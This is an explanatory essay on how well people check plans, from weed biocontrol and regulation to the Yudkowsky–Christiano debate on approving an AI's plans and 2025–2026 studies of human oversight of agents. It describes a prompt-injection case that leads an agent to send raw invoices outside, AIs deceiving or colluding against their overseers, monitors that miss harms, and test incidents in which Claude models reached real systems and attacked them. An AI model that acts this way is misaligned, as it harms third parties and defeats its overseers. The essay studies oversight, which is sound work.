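Reviewers of weed-control agents may now be too strict. In *Successes We May Not Have Had*, Hinz, Schwarzländer and colleagues looked at five insects that had successfully controlled weeds in the United States, and compared the tests done before release with what the insects did afterwards. The tests had generally predicted the risk to other plants correctly or overstated it, yet the researchers concluded that none of the five would be likely to win approval today. Tests can overstate the risk because caged insects and mites often accept plants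 that they ignore outdoors. The gorse spider mite, for example, laid eggs on dwarf beans during testing but never colonises them in the field, according to Landcare Research's *The Biological Control of Weeds Book*. When reviewers refuse a safe insect, the weed keeps spreading or somebody has to spray it. Suckling and Sforza put the net benefit of the main American programmes of the twentieth century at more than $180 million a year.

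*Late lessons* cannot show how common needless precaution is, because all 14 of its hazards were real. The European Environment Agency invited industry representatives to suggest examples, but no suitable ones emerged. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) then searched more thoroughly in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. They collected 88 cases that had been described as regulatory false alarms and concluded that four of them were. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a later chapter by Hansen and Tickner on the same work, lists the four as the swine flu programme of 1976, restrictions on the sweetener saccharin, restrictions on food irradiation, and the American response to a fungal disease of maize.

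A case qualified only if a regulator had acted and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the suspected risk did not exist. About a third of the 88 cases turned out to be real dangers, such as acid rain. In another third, including the long-term effects of mobile phones, the science was still unsettled. Many of the others were scares on which no regulator had acted, such as the supposed link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism. That scare still did a lot of harm, because parents who believed it left their children unprotected against measles.

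Hansen and Tickner conclude that the fear of false alarms is misplaced. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that the original study labelled many highly uncertain risks as "real" without demonstrated harm, for instance by treating a disputed statistical association as proof of a cause. If all the unsettled cases proved harmless, the number of false alarms would rise from 4 to about 33. Many may never be settled, because once a regulator has banned something, few people have a reason to pay for research showing that it was safe. The 88 cases also came from the writings of people who complain about regulation, whereas researchers would need a representative sample of precautionary decisions to find out how often precaution is a mistake.

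The definition also leaves out delay. A good drug that reaches patients two years late is never counted as a false alarm, even if people died waiting for it. Suppose a drug would save 1,000 lives a year if it is safe, and another year of testing has a 5% chance of revealing that it is deadly. There is a 95% chance that the delay causes 1,000 deaths without revealing any danger, an average loss of 950 lives. The extra year is therefore worth it only if discovering the danger would prevent more than 19,000 deaths.

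Given that threshold, how much caution is worthwhile depends on what happens after approval. If doctors would report the deaths quickly and the regulator would withdraw the drug after a few hundred, the extra year of testing does more harm than good. If the deaths would go unnoticed for decades, as they did with asbestos, the extra year could easily be worthwhile, provided a year is long enough to reveal the danger. When a toad or weevil would keep breeding whatever the monitors found, nearly all the protection has to come before release.

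## What have AI safety researchers said about human checks on an AI's plan?

Some AI safety researchers think that a very capable AI could, like the cane toads, do harm that nobody can undo, so the main protection has to come before it acts. One safeguard is to have the AI describe its plan and wait for the operator to approve it. Researchers have argued about this for more than a decade, mostly in essays and online comments. Much of the argument has been between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, and expects advanced AI to kill everyone if developers continue as they are. Christiano, who studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, also thinks there is a good chance of disaster, but he is more hopeful about preventing it.

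### The burning building

Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) is about an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump. The pump has no mind. It contains a small time machine that resets time until it gets an outcome its owner has asked for. The owner can also give each outcome its own chance of a reset. If an outcome would normally happen with probability *p*, and the pump resets it with probability *r*, its final probability is proportional to

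*p* × (1 − *r*)

If there is a 99% chance of a reset when a fair coin lands heads and a 1% chance when it lands tails, the coin will come up tails 99 times out of 100.

In the story, the owner uses a wheelchair and can't reach their mother, who is inside a burning building. The owner shows the pump a photograph of her and makes a reset less likely the farther she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air.

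To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a neighbour has a 1-in-10 chance of carrying her across the street, and the pump keeps one in a billion such outcomes. An explosion has only a one-in-a-million chance of happening, but it would throw her much farther, so the pump keeps one in a thousand of those. The explosion is then ten times as likely as the rescue.

The pump also has an Emergency Regret Button, and the pump almost always resets any outcome in which the owner presses it. A burning beam kills the owner before they can reach the button. The button was meant to steer the pump away from outcomes the owner would regret, but an outcome in which the owner can't press it avoids a reset just as well as one the owner doesn't regret.

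Yudkowsky argues that a request sounds safer than it is because people don't consider the plans they would hate. In his thought experiment, the owner of a wish-granting device asks it to get his mother out of a burning building, and it does so by blowing up the building. Nobody asking a neighbour for help would think to rule that out. If the owner forbids explosions, the mother falls out of a window and breaks her neck. Scientists can make the same mistake. Some early biologists argued that animals would breed less if evolution favoured small populations. When researchers selected for small populations in the laboratory, the animals became cannibals. Yudkowsky thinks the biologists had considered only the solutions they would have used themselves.

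In May 2024 he added a note to the essay because people were citing it as proof that he and MIRI had expected advanced AI to have trouble understanding human values. He denies having argued this, and points out that the example doesn't involve an AI. His point was that human values are complicated, which matters for what an AI would have to want, not for what it could understand or predict. An AI that knows nobody wants their mother blown up therefore doesn't contradict the essay.

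The story is also weaker evidence against human checks than it may seem, because the owner, who failed to think of the explosion, would have rejected it at once if the pump had shown it to them. If anything, this supports making an AI display its plan first. Yudkowsky does add that a more intelligent genie might do something no human would think of, just as no chimpanzee would think of a nuclear weapon. A chimpanzee shown a diagram of the weapon wouldn't object to it, so displaying a plan helps only if the operator can recognise the danger in it.

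### An AI that only displays plans

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky proposed an AI that would display plans without carrying them out. He was helping to run GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and was assessing the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI. He called his proposal a "tool" and contrasted it with an "agent". Both first calculate which action would score highest on some measure, given a fixed set of data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool shows the user the action, its likely intermediate effects and other options that scored well.

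Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which compares routes and displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can ignore it or change the settings. He argued that the software has no reason to trick anyone, because displaying the result is just its next instruction and it gains nothing if the user accepts the route. He thought a highly capable AI could work the same way, as long as programmers could separate the step that scores the options from the step that acts on them.

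Karnofsky had little faith in expert review alone. He imagined that the institute had designed an AI with goals it believed were safe, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the argument for its safety. He still put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 90% if somebody switched the AI on and let it reshape the world. In his view, complex plans usually fail without feedback. A tool appealed to him because people could try its suggestions one at a time and learn from the results. Once they had seen that a particular kind of request was safe, they could also let the tool collect data with less supervision.

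Yudkowsky replied that year that a planning tool might be the right design, but that "just show the plan" leaves out most of the difficulty. Such a tool has to work out what the user wants, predict the effects of actions, search for good plans and explain the result. Karnofsky treated the explanation as an ordinary display, like a map. But if someone asks a chess computer why they should move a pawn, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible positions. If an AI recommends a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer, nobody can tell from reading the sequence whether the protein will even fold into the predicted shape.

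The protein example is a good argument against approving a plan just by reading it. A laboratory could make the protein and determine its shape without understanding how the AI had chosen it, and doctors could then test the protein on patients. Karnofsky wanted this sort of feedback. Testing would still miss rare and delayed harms, as drug trials do, and it would be no use for a plan that people could try only once.

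If designers require an AI to give explanations that people understand, they have to specify what counts as a good explanation. Yudkowsky thought each obvious answer had its own problem. If the AI chooses whatever message gives the user the most accurate beliefs, it has to model how the user will react, and its choice of message becomes a way of influencing them. In an example he adapted from a reader, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The AI replies, accurately, that the patient will soon die of it. The patient commits suicide, so the disease is gone at no cost. If the AI instead chooses whichever message makes the user happiest with the expected result, it may choose a false one.

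These failures depend on the AI choosing its words for their effect on the user, which Karnofsky had tried to rule out. His tool would summarise the calculation it had already done, as Google Maps does. But a map can show nearly everything that matters about a route, while a summary of a complicated plan has to leave most of it out. The program has to select what the user needs to know, and a poor selection could hide a serious harm without any intention to deceive. Yudkowsky's examples still don't show that a tool would be as dangerous as an agent, because a user who distrusts the summary can choose not to act on it. Yudkowsky also admitted that he had not got far in working out exactly what people gain by having a human approve an AI's suggestion.

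*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a newer, similar design called Scientist AI. Developers would train it to explain events and estimate how likely each explanation is, rather than to pursue goals. This should make it less likely to mislead, but people would still have to judge whether its explanations covered everything important. Others doubt that developers can keep systems that explain separate from systems that pursue goals. Language models learn from text that people wrote in pursuit of goals, and companies have found it easy to turn them into agents.

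### A genie that describes its plan first

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "genie" to this debate in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He contrasted genies with "sovereigns", which pursue long-term goals on their own. According to *Superintelligence 15*, a guide for an online reading group, Bostrom suggested that either kind of AI could preview its actions.

The guide points out that the preview may not prevent a catastrophe if the genie is wrong about what its user values. The future is too big to describe in a short conversation, so the genie has to pick out the details it thinks the user will care about. The preview helps if the genie suspects that a detail might matter, but the genie won't mention a detail if it has no idea that it matters.

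The reviewers at Southern Indian Lake left out the mercury because they didn't foresee it. A genie might predict the mercury exactly but leave it out of a ten-page summary because it didn't know that people ate the pike. To find out, the operator would have to think of asking about the fish.

From 2015, Yudkowsky and others developed the idea on Arbital, a website that explained technical subjects. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* adds that a genie could question its users before and during the work, and that building a safe one might be "insanely difficult" instead of "impossibly difficult". *Safe plan identification and verification* divides the problem of agreeing on a plan into three parts. The AI has to identify outcomes in which it has completed the task, the AI has to find an acceptable way to reach one without bad side effects, and the user has to be able to verify that the plan is acceptable,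 asking further questions if necessary. Arbital lists all of this as a problem to solve, so its contributors did not assume that an operator could tell whether a plan was acceptable just by reading it.

*Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (Yudkowsky, 2016) uses the example of an AI asked to paint all the cars on Earth pink. The AI shouldn't run anyone over, use poisonous paint because it is cheaper, or paint everything that might conceivably be a car. It also shouldn't build tiny self-copying machines that keep multiplying after the last car is pink. If it does build such machines, the "abort" button has to stop them as well as the AI.

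One idea is to have the AI avoid large effects of any kind unless the task needs them, and tell the user about the large ones that remain. To recognise every bad effect, the AI would need to know most of what people care about. Yudkowsky hoped that a big effect would be easier to define than a bad one. An AI that avoided or reported every big effect would also cover the big bad ones. If the method works, operators would have fewer effects to check, and the AI would report a large effect even without knowing why anyone would mind.

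But the AI might minimise its measured impact perversely, for example by altering people's brains so they don't notice the pink cars. It might also cancel out the good effects that the user wanted. The size of an impact is also hard to measure. A measure based on the quantity of material moved would have ranked the mercury at Southern Indian Lake far below the eroded clay. The mercury mattered only to people who fished there.

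A related proposal is to have the AI prefer plans that resemble ones people have already approved, and flag any unusual steps. For example, if someone asks for a burrito, the AI should cook it instead of assembling it with nanotechnology. This would help human reviewers, whose experience is most useful with familiar plans. But the more closely an AI keeps to familiar methods, the less it can do that people couldn't have planned themselves.

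### Christiano's objections on Arbital

In comments on Arbital in 2015, Christiano objected that asking a human provided "relatively little safety at a great cost". He preferred an AI that predicts what a person would say if asked and acts on that prediction. He argued that the genie needs a person for every medium- or long-term decision, which would soon become impractical. The burden could also multiply, because people may need advice from other AI systems to make those decisions, and those systems would have to consult people too. If every decision requires ten others, one decision at the top leads to 10 at the next level, then 100, then 1,000.

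To make the comparison exact, Christiano described a "pseudo-genie", a version of any genie that is safe as long as it consults a human. The pseudo-genie consults the human only occasionally. The rest of the time, it predicts the human's answer and proceeds as if it had received it. Christiano claimed that this could cause a catastrophe only if the prediction was wrong or the original genie would have caused one anyway. He also made the stronger claim that, if the human behaved sensibly, a wrong prediction that led to catastrophe would have to be obviously and badly wrong. He didn't expect a competent system to make that kind of mistake about whether its user wanted to die.

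Yudkowsky (2015) mostly accepted the weaker claim but doubted that the predictions would be good enough, because small errors could add up. Suppose an operator has a 1% chance of raising a vital objection on each of 100 independent occasions. The operator has a 63% chance of raising it at least once, but a system that always assumes the most likely response will predict silence all 100 times. Christiano had already suggested a possible remedy: training the system to flag any instruction with even a 1% chance of provoking a strong objection.

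Yudkowsky also considered a genie that gives the operator ten chances to catch the same problem from different angles. If each chance independently had a 50% probability of failing, the operator would miss the problem only about once in 1,000 times. But he expected that someone who overlooked the problem once would probably overlook it again. Because of this correlation, extra checks by the same person, like extra reviewers with the same training, would add much less safety than independent checks would.

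Yudkowsky's most serious worry, which he raised earlier in the exchange on Arbital, was how the AI would choose its proposals. An AI that searches for plans its operator will approve may find one that the operator approves by mistake. The AI could correctly predict the approval, and the plan could still kill the operator. An operator who wrongly approves one dangerous plan in 100 may be a decent safeguard against randomly chosen plans, but a much worse one against an AI that searches for the plan they would wrongly approve. Christiano agreed that something could go wrong if the AI optimised its plans to avoid objections, but said a design should never do this. Yudkowsky answered that Christiano had not yet described a design that clearly avoided it.

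This worry counts against relying on the operator's actual approval at least as much as against relying on an AI's prediction of it. The two mainly argued about whether an AI could stand in for the operator, and said much less about how good the operator's own judgment was. In his stronger claim, Christiano assumes that the human behaves sensibly. But he said the relevant ability was that of humans working with other genies, which is harder for sceptics to argue against than the ability of a person reading a plan alone.

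In a later comment on the 2016 list of problems, Christiano said he would rather have people reject plans with huge side effects, and let the AI learn from those rejections, than define side effects in advance. Yudkowsky replied on Arbital that he was nervous about whether anyone could test their disagreement before mistakes became disastrous.

### "AGI Ruin" and the limits of checking

Yudkowsky made his strongest case against human checking in *AGI Ruin*, an essay from June 2022 that MIRI also publishes. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, and here it means an AI more capable than people in almost every field. The essay is a numbered list of reasons to expect disaster. Points 28 to 30 amount to this argument:

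1. The AI is smarter than its operators in the field where it is working, so they can't consider every option it considers or foresee every effect of its proposals.
2. A proposal takes effect through the real world, which nobody fully understands, so people can't tell by inspecting it whether its consequences will be good.
3. Any proposal powerful enough to save the world, unless people could already carry it out themselves, will depend on facts that the AI has discovered and they don't know.
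4. Therefore no proposal is both powerful enough to save the world and safe to carry out because humans have checked it.

Saving the world, for Yudkowsky, means stopping anyone else from building an AI that kills everyone. He calls an action that does this a "pivotal act". His usual example is destroying all the specialised chips that AI runs on. He does not recommend this and uses it only to show how much power a pivotal act would take.

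The first two premises are true of ordinary plans if they mean only that people can't foresee everything. Nobody could foresee every effect of the Churchill River diversion, and nobody fully understands how a new drug acts on the body. But that doesn't mean reviewers learn nothing useful by inspecting a plan. If the second premise means that inspection is useless, it already contains most of the conclusion.

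Yudkowsky doesn't demand certainty. Elsewhere in the essay, he says he would accept an AGI that completed a pivotal task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. To support his conclusion, he has to show that human checking would fail to meet even that standard.

The argument depends more on the third premise. Yudkowsky compares the operators to thirteenth-century people shown the design of an air conditioner. They could study every part and still not understand why the air comes out cold, because the machine depends on physics they don't know. But they could build one and feel the air. They might also learn the physics from a patient teacher, since people can often follow an explanation of something they could never have discovered.

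He replies that building the machine to see what happens is fine for an air conditioner, but that a failure with a dangerous AGI would leave nobody to try again. He also points out that the AI might lie when it teaches its operators about the plan, since an AI that wants to deceive them can choose what to show them. He compares checking its plan to checking the plan of an equally smart person who is trying to fool you. This argument is much stronger if the AI is hostile. An honest AI could still overlook a harm or explain it badly, but it would not look for the harms its operators were least likely to notice.

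Christiano has acknowledged that people may face a hard choice even if the AI isn't deceiving them. If an AI recommends a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with a physics argument that nobody can follow, the operators can either approve the design and see what happens, or refuse and give up everything useful the AI could do that they couldn't understand.

### Is it easier to check a plan than to make one?

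Christiano answered the essay the same month in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He thought Yudkowsky's claim about checking was "probably wrong and clearly overconfident", because in almost every field of research and development, verifying good work is much easier than producing it.

For example, it takes some effort to find two whole numbers larger than 1 whose product is 8,633, but anyone can check that 89 × 97 is right. The person checking doesn't need to know how someone found the answer. If plans work like this, an operator could safely use ideas they would never have had.

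But checking that a plan does no serious harm may be hard even when checking that it works is easy. An engineer confirming that a channel will carry water to a power station has only one thing to check, but confirming that the channel won't cause serious harm means ruling out every way it might, including ways nobody has described. Nobody has an exact definition of a safe plan, and some researchers say that checking is easiest in fields where people can state exactly what they want, such as mathematics and computer science.

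Reviewing a plan is easier if someone else looks for the harms. A critic needs to find only one serious problem to show that a plan is dangerous, and other people may be able to check that problem quickly. Christiano suggests training one AI to raise convincing objections to another AI's proposals, so that the operator can judge the objections instead of having to think of them all.

Yudkowsky objects to this too in his essay, arguing that sufficiently intelligent AIs could cooperate against the people who set them against each other. For instance, one AI might design a dangerous machine and offer to share the gains with the AI that was supposed to criticise the design. Christiano replies that his scheme doesn't depend on what the critic wants, because developers would keep training until they had a system that raised good objections. He also expects early AI systems to be too messy to make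 reliable deals by reading each other's code. His reply is more convincing for harms that developers can test, because they can reward a critic for finding a real problem. If nobody can tell that a critic has kept quiet about something, training can't correct the omission.

Researchers also disagree about whether an AI would learn to manipulate its judges before it became useful. Christiano thinks research ability could easily come first, since developers would train the AI mainly for research and give it tools for that work. Yudkowsky expects an AI capable of a pivotal act to also be very good at manipulating people. If he is right, an operator who listened to two AIs argue might side with the more persuasive one.

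Christiano also thinks AI systems could reduce the danger through many smaller contributions, such as better safety research and convincing demonstrations of the risk, so no single enormous action has to save the world. This matters because the third premise of the argument about checking concerns only very powerful proposals. Operators might not be able to check a plan to destroy every AI chip on Earth, but they might well be able to check a proposed experiment, and they could learn from it if it went wrong. Yudkowsky answers that anything weak enough to be safe would be too weak to stop another developer from building a deadly AI soon afterwards. The two therefore disagree about what operators would need to approve, as well as how well operators could judge it.

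Christiano concedes that human checking might fail completely against some dangers. An AI might tamper with the sensors that people use to monitor it, in a way they couldn't recognise even if they examined the proposed action for a very long time. Other actions might have no effects that people could understand until many years later, and by then the world might have become too complicated for them to judge whether those effects were good. He thinks researchers may find ways to deal with such cases, but doesn't claim that anyone has. Neither he nor Yudkowsky estimates how common such cases would be or supports his view of human checking with figures on how well people have done it.

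## How well do people check the plans of today's AI systems?

Christiano and Yudkowsky gave no figures when they argued about human checking, but since 2025 researchers have measured how well people judge what an AI is about to do. The AI is usually an agent, a language model that uses tools such as a web browser to work through a task in several steps, such as paying a bill or deleting files. A person could understand any of its plans, so checking them should be much easier than judging a plan that depends on physics nobody knows.

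### Correcting a plan before it runs

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) gave 248 people an AI assistant and six everyday tasks, such as paying off a credit card, setting an alarm and planning a trip to Japan. The assistant, which ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an old model, wrote a step-by-step plan and carried it out in a simulation. One group could edit the plan before it ran, another could check and correct each action as it came up, a third could do both, and the last could do neither.

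Three of the six plans had flaws. Among people who couldn't edit the plans, 79% to 97% trusted each flawed plan to produce the right result. He and colleagues had expected editing to make people more critical, but in every group, trust matched the plan's quality only about half the time.

Editing made the plans slightly worse on average, because people spoiled good plans as well as repairing bad ones. The assistant's plan for setting the alarm was perfect, and it succeeded about nine times in ten when people left it alone, but about eight in ten when they could edit it. In a currency task, the assistant combined two transactions into one step, so it carried out only one of them. Nobody could succeed without editing that plan, but only 10–13% of those who could edit it got the right result.

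Correcting individual actions helped most with the trip to Japan. The plan was fine, but the assistant tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Success rose from about 5% to 22% when people could intervene. They could not have caught this error by reading the plan, because the assistant made it while carrying out the plan.

Across all six tasks, people who could edit the plan and correct the actions succeeded 56% of the time, compared with 54% for people who could do neither. Chance could explain the gap. Checking took more mental effort and left people less confident in their decisions.

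The experiment's design may explain some of these failures. In the study by He and colleagues, a plan was marked down if one step contained two actions, a rule that participants had learned only minutes earlier, and the bonus for a good plan was 5 pence. Someone moving their own money would probably check the plan more carefully. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) similarly criticizes most controlled studies in the field for using artificial checking tasks.

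A study of spreadsheet work had more encouraging results. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) describes an agent that divides its work into steps, which the user can inspect and change as they happen. The 16 people who tried it caught errors they would have missed by reviewing the finished spreadsheet. The study was small and the researchers were testing their own design, but as with the trip to Japan, people did better when they could watch the work than when they could only approve it once.

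### What the reviewer can see

An agent's request for permission can look harmless when the reason to refuse it lies several steps earlier. Suppose a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has already approved the auditor, and the file name is ordinary.

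Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse 12 requests each. Half of the requests broke a restriction that the user had set. The volunteers saw one of four displays, each with 20 people:

| What the reviewer saw | Forbidden requests approved | Permitted requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
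| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Also the exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The researchers wrote the requests, so they knew which ones were forbidden, including those that people refused. The first column of percentages is therefore a true miss rate, which the records of dams, drugs and rules almost never provide.

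Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Spelling out the combined effect lowered the miss rate by another 8 points, but chance could explain that. When the breach depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 requests with either display.

Even with the best display, people approved about a quarter of the requests that broke a rule printed on the screen. They were unpaid volunteers reviewing made-up invoices, so a careful accountant might do better. But they only had to compare each request with a rule, and weren't asked to think of harms the rule had left out.

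Half of the requests in the experiment were forbidden, a far higher share than anyone would meet at work. If the real share were 1 in 1,000 and people judged requests as accurately as they did with the best display, only about 1 in 3,500 approved requests would be forbidden. But reviewers would also refuse nearly 190 permitted requests for every forbidden one they stopped, and few people would put up with that many false alarms for long.

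A better display can also make people too confident. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people using a web-browsing agent. In the first study, people asked the agent how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. One person ordering a pizza read in the log that the agent had added three items to the basket and believed this, although the basket held only two.

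The researchers then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their judgments were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, their confidence that the agent was right was 0.85 standard deviations higher with the new display than with the old one. With only 12 people, the study could easily have missed a modest gain in accuracy. People's explanations are still worrying, because when they accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent had gone about the task in a reasonable way.

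In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), the 36 participants tested an agent's code and inspected the results, but they never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They checked what they had thought to check and felt that this was enough.

### Why people approve almost everything

Claude Code is a programming agent made by Anthropic. According to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission to act but reject 39% of the plans it shows them.

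Neither figure measures how well people check. If 97% of the requests are harmless, approving 97% could be exactly right, and a user may reject a plan because they wanted a different feature. But the gap suggests that people read plans and mostly approve smaller requests without reading them. This is encouraging for the genie proposal, in which the operator approves a plan, at least if the AI doesn't also ask for approval of every step.

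Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 testers hired through a research company. Partway through each session, it replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command that the tester should have refused. Only 143 testers (13.6%) did. Testers refused about 17% of the time when the command came early in a session, but only about 5% of the time when it came after 50 or more requests.

An AI classifier, a program that sorts commands into safe and dangerous, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers would have been little use as a backup, because they caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier let through, compared with 137 of the 937 that it blocked.

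Anthropic published these figures to justify letting the classifier replace the requests by default, so it had an interest in the results. The testers' own work was also not at risk. The company's evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that its safety system had already flagged, 6.3% of those with human approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. An AI model did the grading, and people who choose to approve each action by hand may be doing riskier work. Still, these problems seem unlikely to make 13.6% a good result for a command that was meant to look dangerous.

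Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for when people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention. Programmers may face hundreds of approval requests a day. If each took 33 seconds, the median for the best display in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, 200 requests would take nearly two hours. Almost all would be harmless, so a programmer who read every one carefully might go weeks without finding anything wrong.

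Even a careful reader would learn very little from many approval requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling people's files and traces 105 of them partly to problems with the user's review. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31 cases, including some of those 80, the request was uninformative. For example, a request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but the script could contain anything.

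People then find ways to avoid the requests. By June 2026, about half of those who used Claude Code from the command line had written a rule approving commands in advance, and nearly all of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests switched off. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, tiredness or a deadline, so these figures don't show that people trust the AI.

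The obvious remedy is to ask users for approval less often and explain more each time. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that users get the most information when they approve a plan or a file edit, and the least when they approve a single command, the most common request. It also cites Anthropic's figure that confining Claude Code to a closed-off part of the computer cut approval requests by 84%.

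Approving whole plans has its own drawback, because an agent may depart from a good plan or meet something the plan didn't cover. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that nobody can list all of an agent's possible actions and failures beforehand, so people have to supervise it while it works. That is probably right, but such supervision brings back the interruptions that wore people out before.

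### Simulated tests that reached real systems

The people in these experiments were mostly checking small requests in a hurry. In 2026, specialists at Anthropic and a partner company, Irregular, overlooked something in tests they had designed themselves.

Anthropic regularly tests how well its models can break into computers, so that it knows what safeguards they need before release. Another company, Irregular, built some of the tests. Each gave a model a fictional target and a piece of secret information to find. The instructions said the model was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet. Neither company knew this, because of a misunderstanding between them, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Claude models reached the internet and entered the systems of three real organisations.

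The designers had considered internet access, since they told the models they had none. Like the assessors who expected a plastic liner to contain a mine's pollution, they relied on a barrier without making sure that it worked. Anthropic says that checking every possible connection beforehand, or watching the logs as the tests ran, would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

Two other details would have been harmless if the barrier had kept the simulation sealed. The instructions set no limits on where a model could look for the secret, and one of the fictional companies had the same name as a real website. Together with the open connection, these details gave a model a reason to attack a real company. A reviewer who checked each detail separately could have approved them all.

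The earliest of the three incidents took place in April. Anthropic began looking for such cases on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test, and found all three by the next day. The hard part was therefore thinking to look for them. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything.

Anthropic had used AI agents to help find the relevant records among about 141,000 test runs, but the agents overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff discovered the omission in August while gathering records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The overlooked runs included a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found no other incidents as serious.

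Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July, it described them as closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because the models had believed they were in a simulation. In September, it withdrew that claim in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. It now thought the models had tended to dismiss evidence that their surroundings were real, and that they had pursued their task recklessly. Anthropic had not anticipated this from its pre-release tests, partly because none of them had mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real world.

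One model, Claude Mythos 5, noted early in its run that its next step would be a real attack if the internet was real, but then dismissed that possibility. A person reading along might have stopped it, so part of the problem was that nobody was there to see the warning.

These incidents don't provide a useful failure rate. The first three involved six of the 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500, but people had reviewed far fewer plans than that, since they ran the same approved exercises many times. All four incidents came from exercises built by the same partner, so they may reflect a single repeated mistake.

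### Can AI supply the missing foresight?

AI is already better than people at some of this checking. Anthropic's classifier is one example. Another is a program built by Hossain and colleagues that tracks where each file came from, which detected 89% of 120 forbidden actions. When they let it block actions, the share of an agent's test runs that ended in a forbidden effect fell from 43% to 5%. Unlike people, programs don't get bored after 50 requests. But both the classifier and this program look for harms that somebody has described, such as destroying data or breaking a rule that the user wrote down.

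An AI checker may also share the planner's mistake. Anthropic tested whether its newer monitoring systems would have caught the incidents. The systems that block dangerous actions as they happen did well. But one that reads a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the monitor also accepted the model's argument that it was in a simulation. Reviewers who trained on the same textbooks have the same problem, and it could be worse when the planner and the checker are versions of the same model.

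AI can help predict the size of an effect that somebody has already named. When predicting the results of economic experiments, for instance, it comfortably beats a guess of zero effect, which many human experts fail to do.

Judging a whole proposal seems to be harder for AI. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by an AI. They then picked 92 pairs in which the researchers clearly preferred one proposal, and asked AI models to choose between the two. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher. Guessing would score 50%, and the margin of error was about 10 points either way, so even the best model may have been little better than chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, which were among the strongest models at other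 work, scored near chance. Baig and colleagues still think future models could close the gap, partly because Fable 5 reached 69% on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions.

These scores measure agreement with experts, not accuracy. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked better, so a model that disagreed with the researchers may sometimes have been right. The researchers agreed with one another only an estimated 53% of the time before they discussed the proposals. Baig and colleagues raised that figure by keeping only strongly held judgments and pairs with a wide gap in scores. The test shows that current models are poor substitutes for an expert reviewer of research proposals, but it doesn't measure how much the models or the experts foresee.

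The models had to judge each proposal without seeing any results, much like an operator approving a plan before it is carried out. But the test didn't require them to find harmful side effects that nobody had listed, which is where an AI reviewer could help most.

An AI trained on far more text than any specialist has read might well identify more possible harms than a panel would, and it can easily produce a long list. But if it lists 1,000 possible harms and three are real, someone still has to find those three, and an operator with that much to read could soon be as tired as the users of Claude Code.

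Testing this fairly is also difficult. A researcher could give an AI the 1974 forecasts for Southern Indian Lake and ask what they left out, but an AI trained on later studies of reservoirs would already know about the mercury. A fair test would need projects whose side effects were discovered after the AI's training ended. For harms that take as long to appear as those of asbestos, the results would arrive decades after people stopped using that model.

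## Do the human records carry over to plans from a capable AI?

Nobody has yet tested people on plans from an AI far more capable than they are, so anyone who wants to predict how operators would do has to argue from other cases. The simplest such argument is:

1. Expert reviewers miss some serious effects of human plans.
2. Plans from a highly capable AI would be at least as hard to judge.
3. So operators would miss some serious effects of the AI's plans too.

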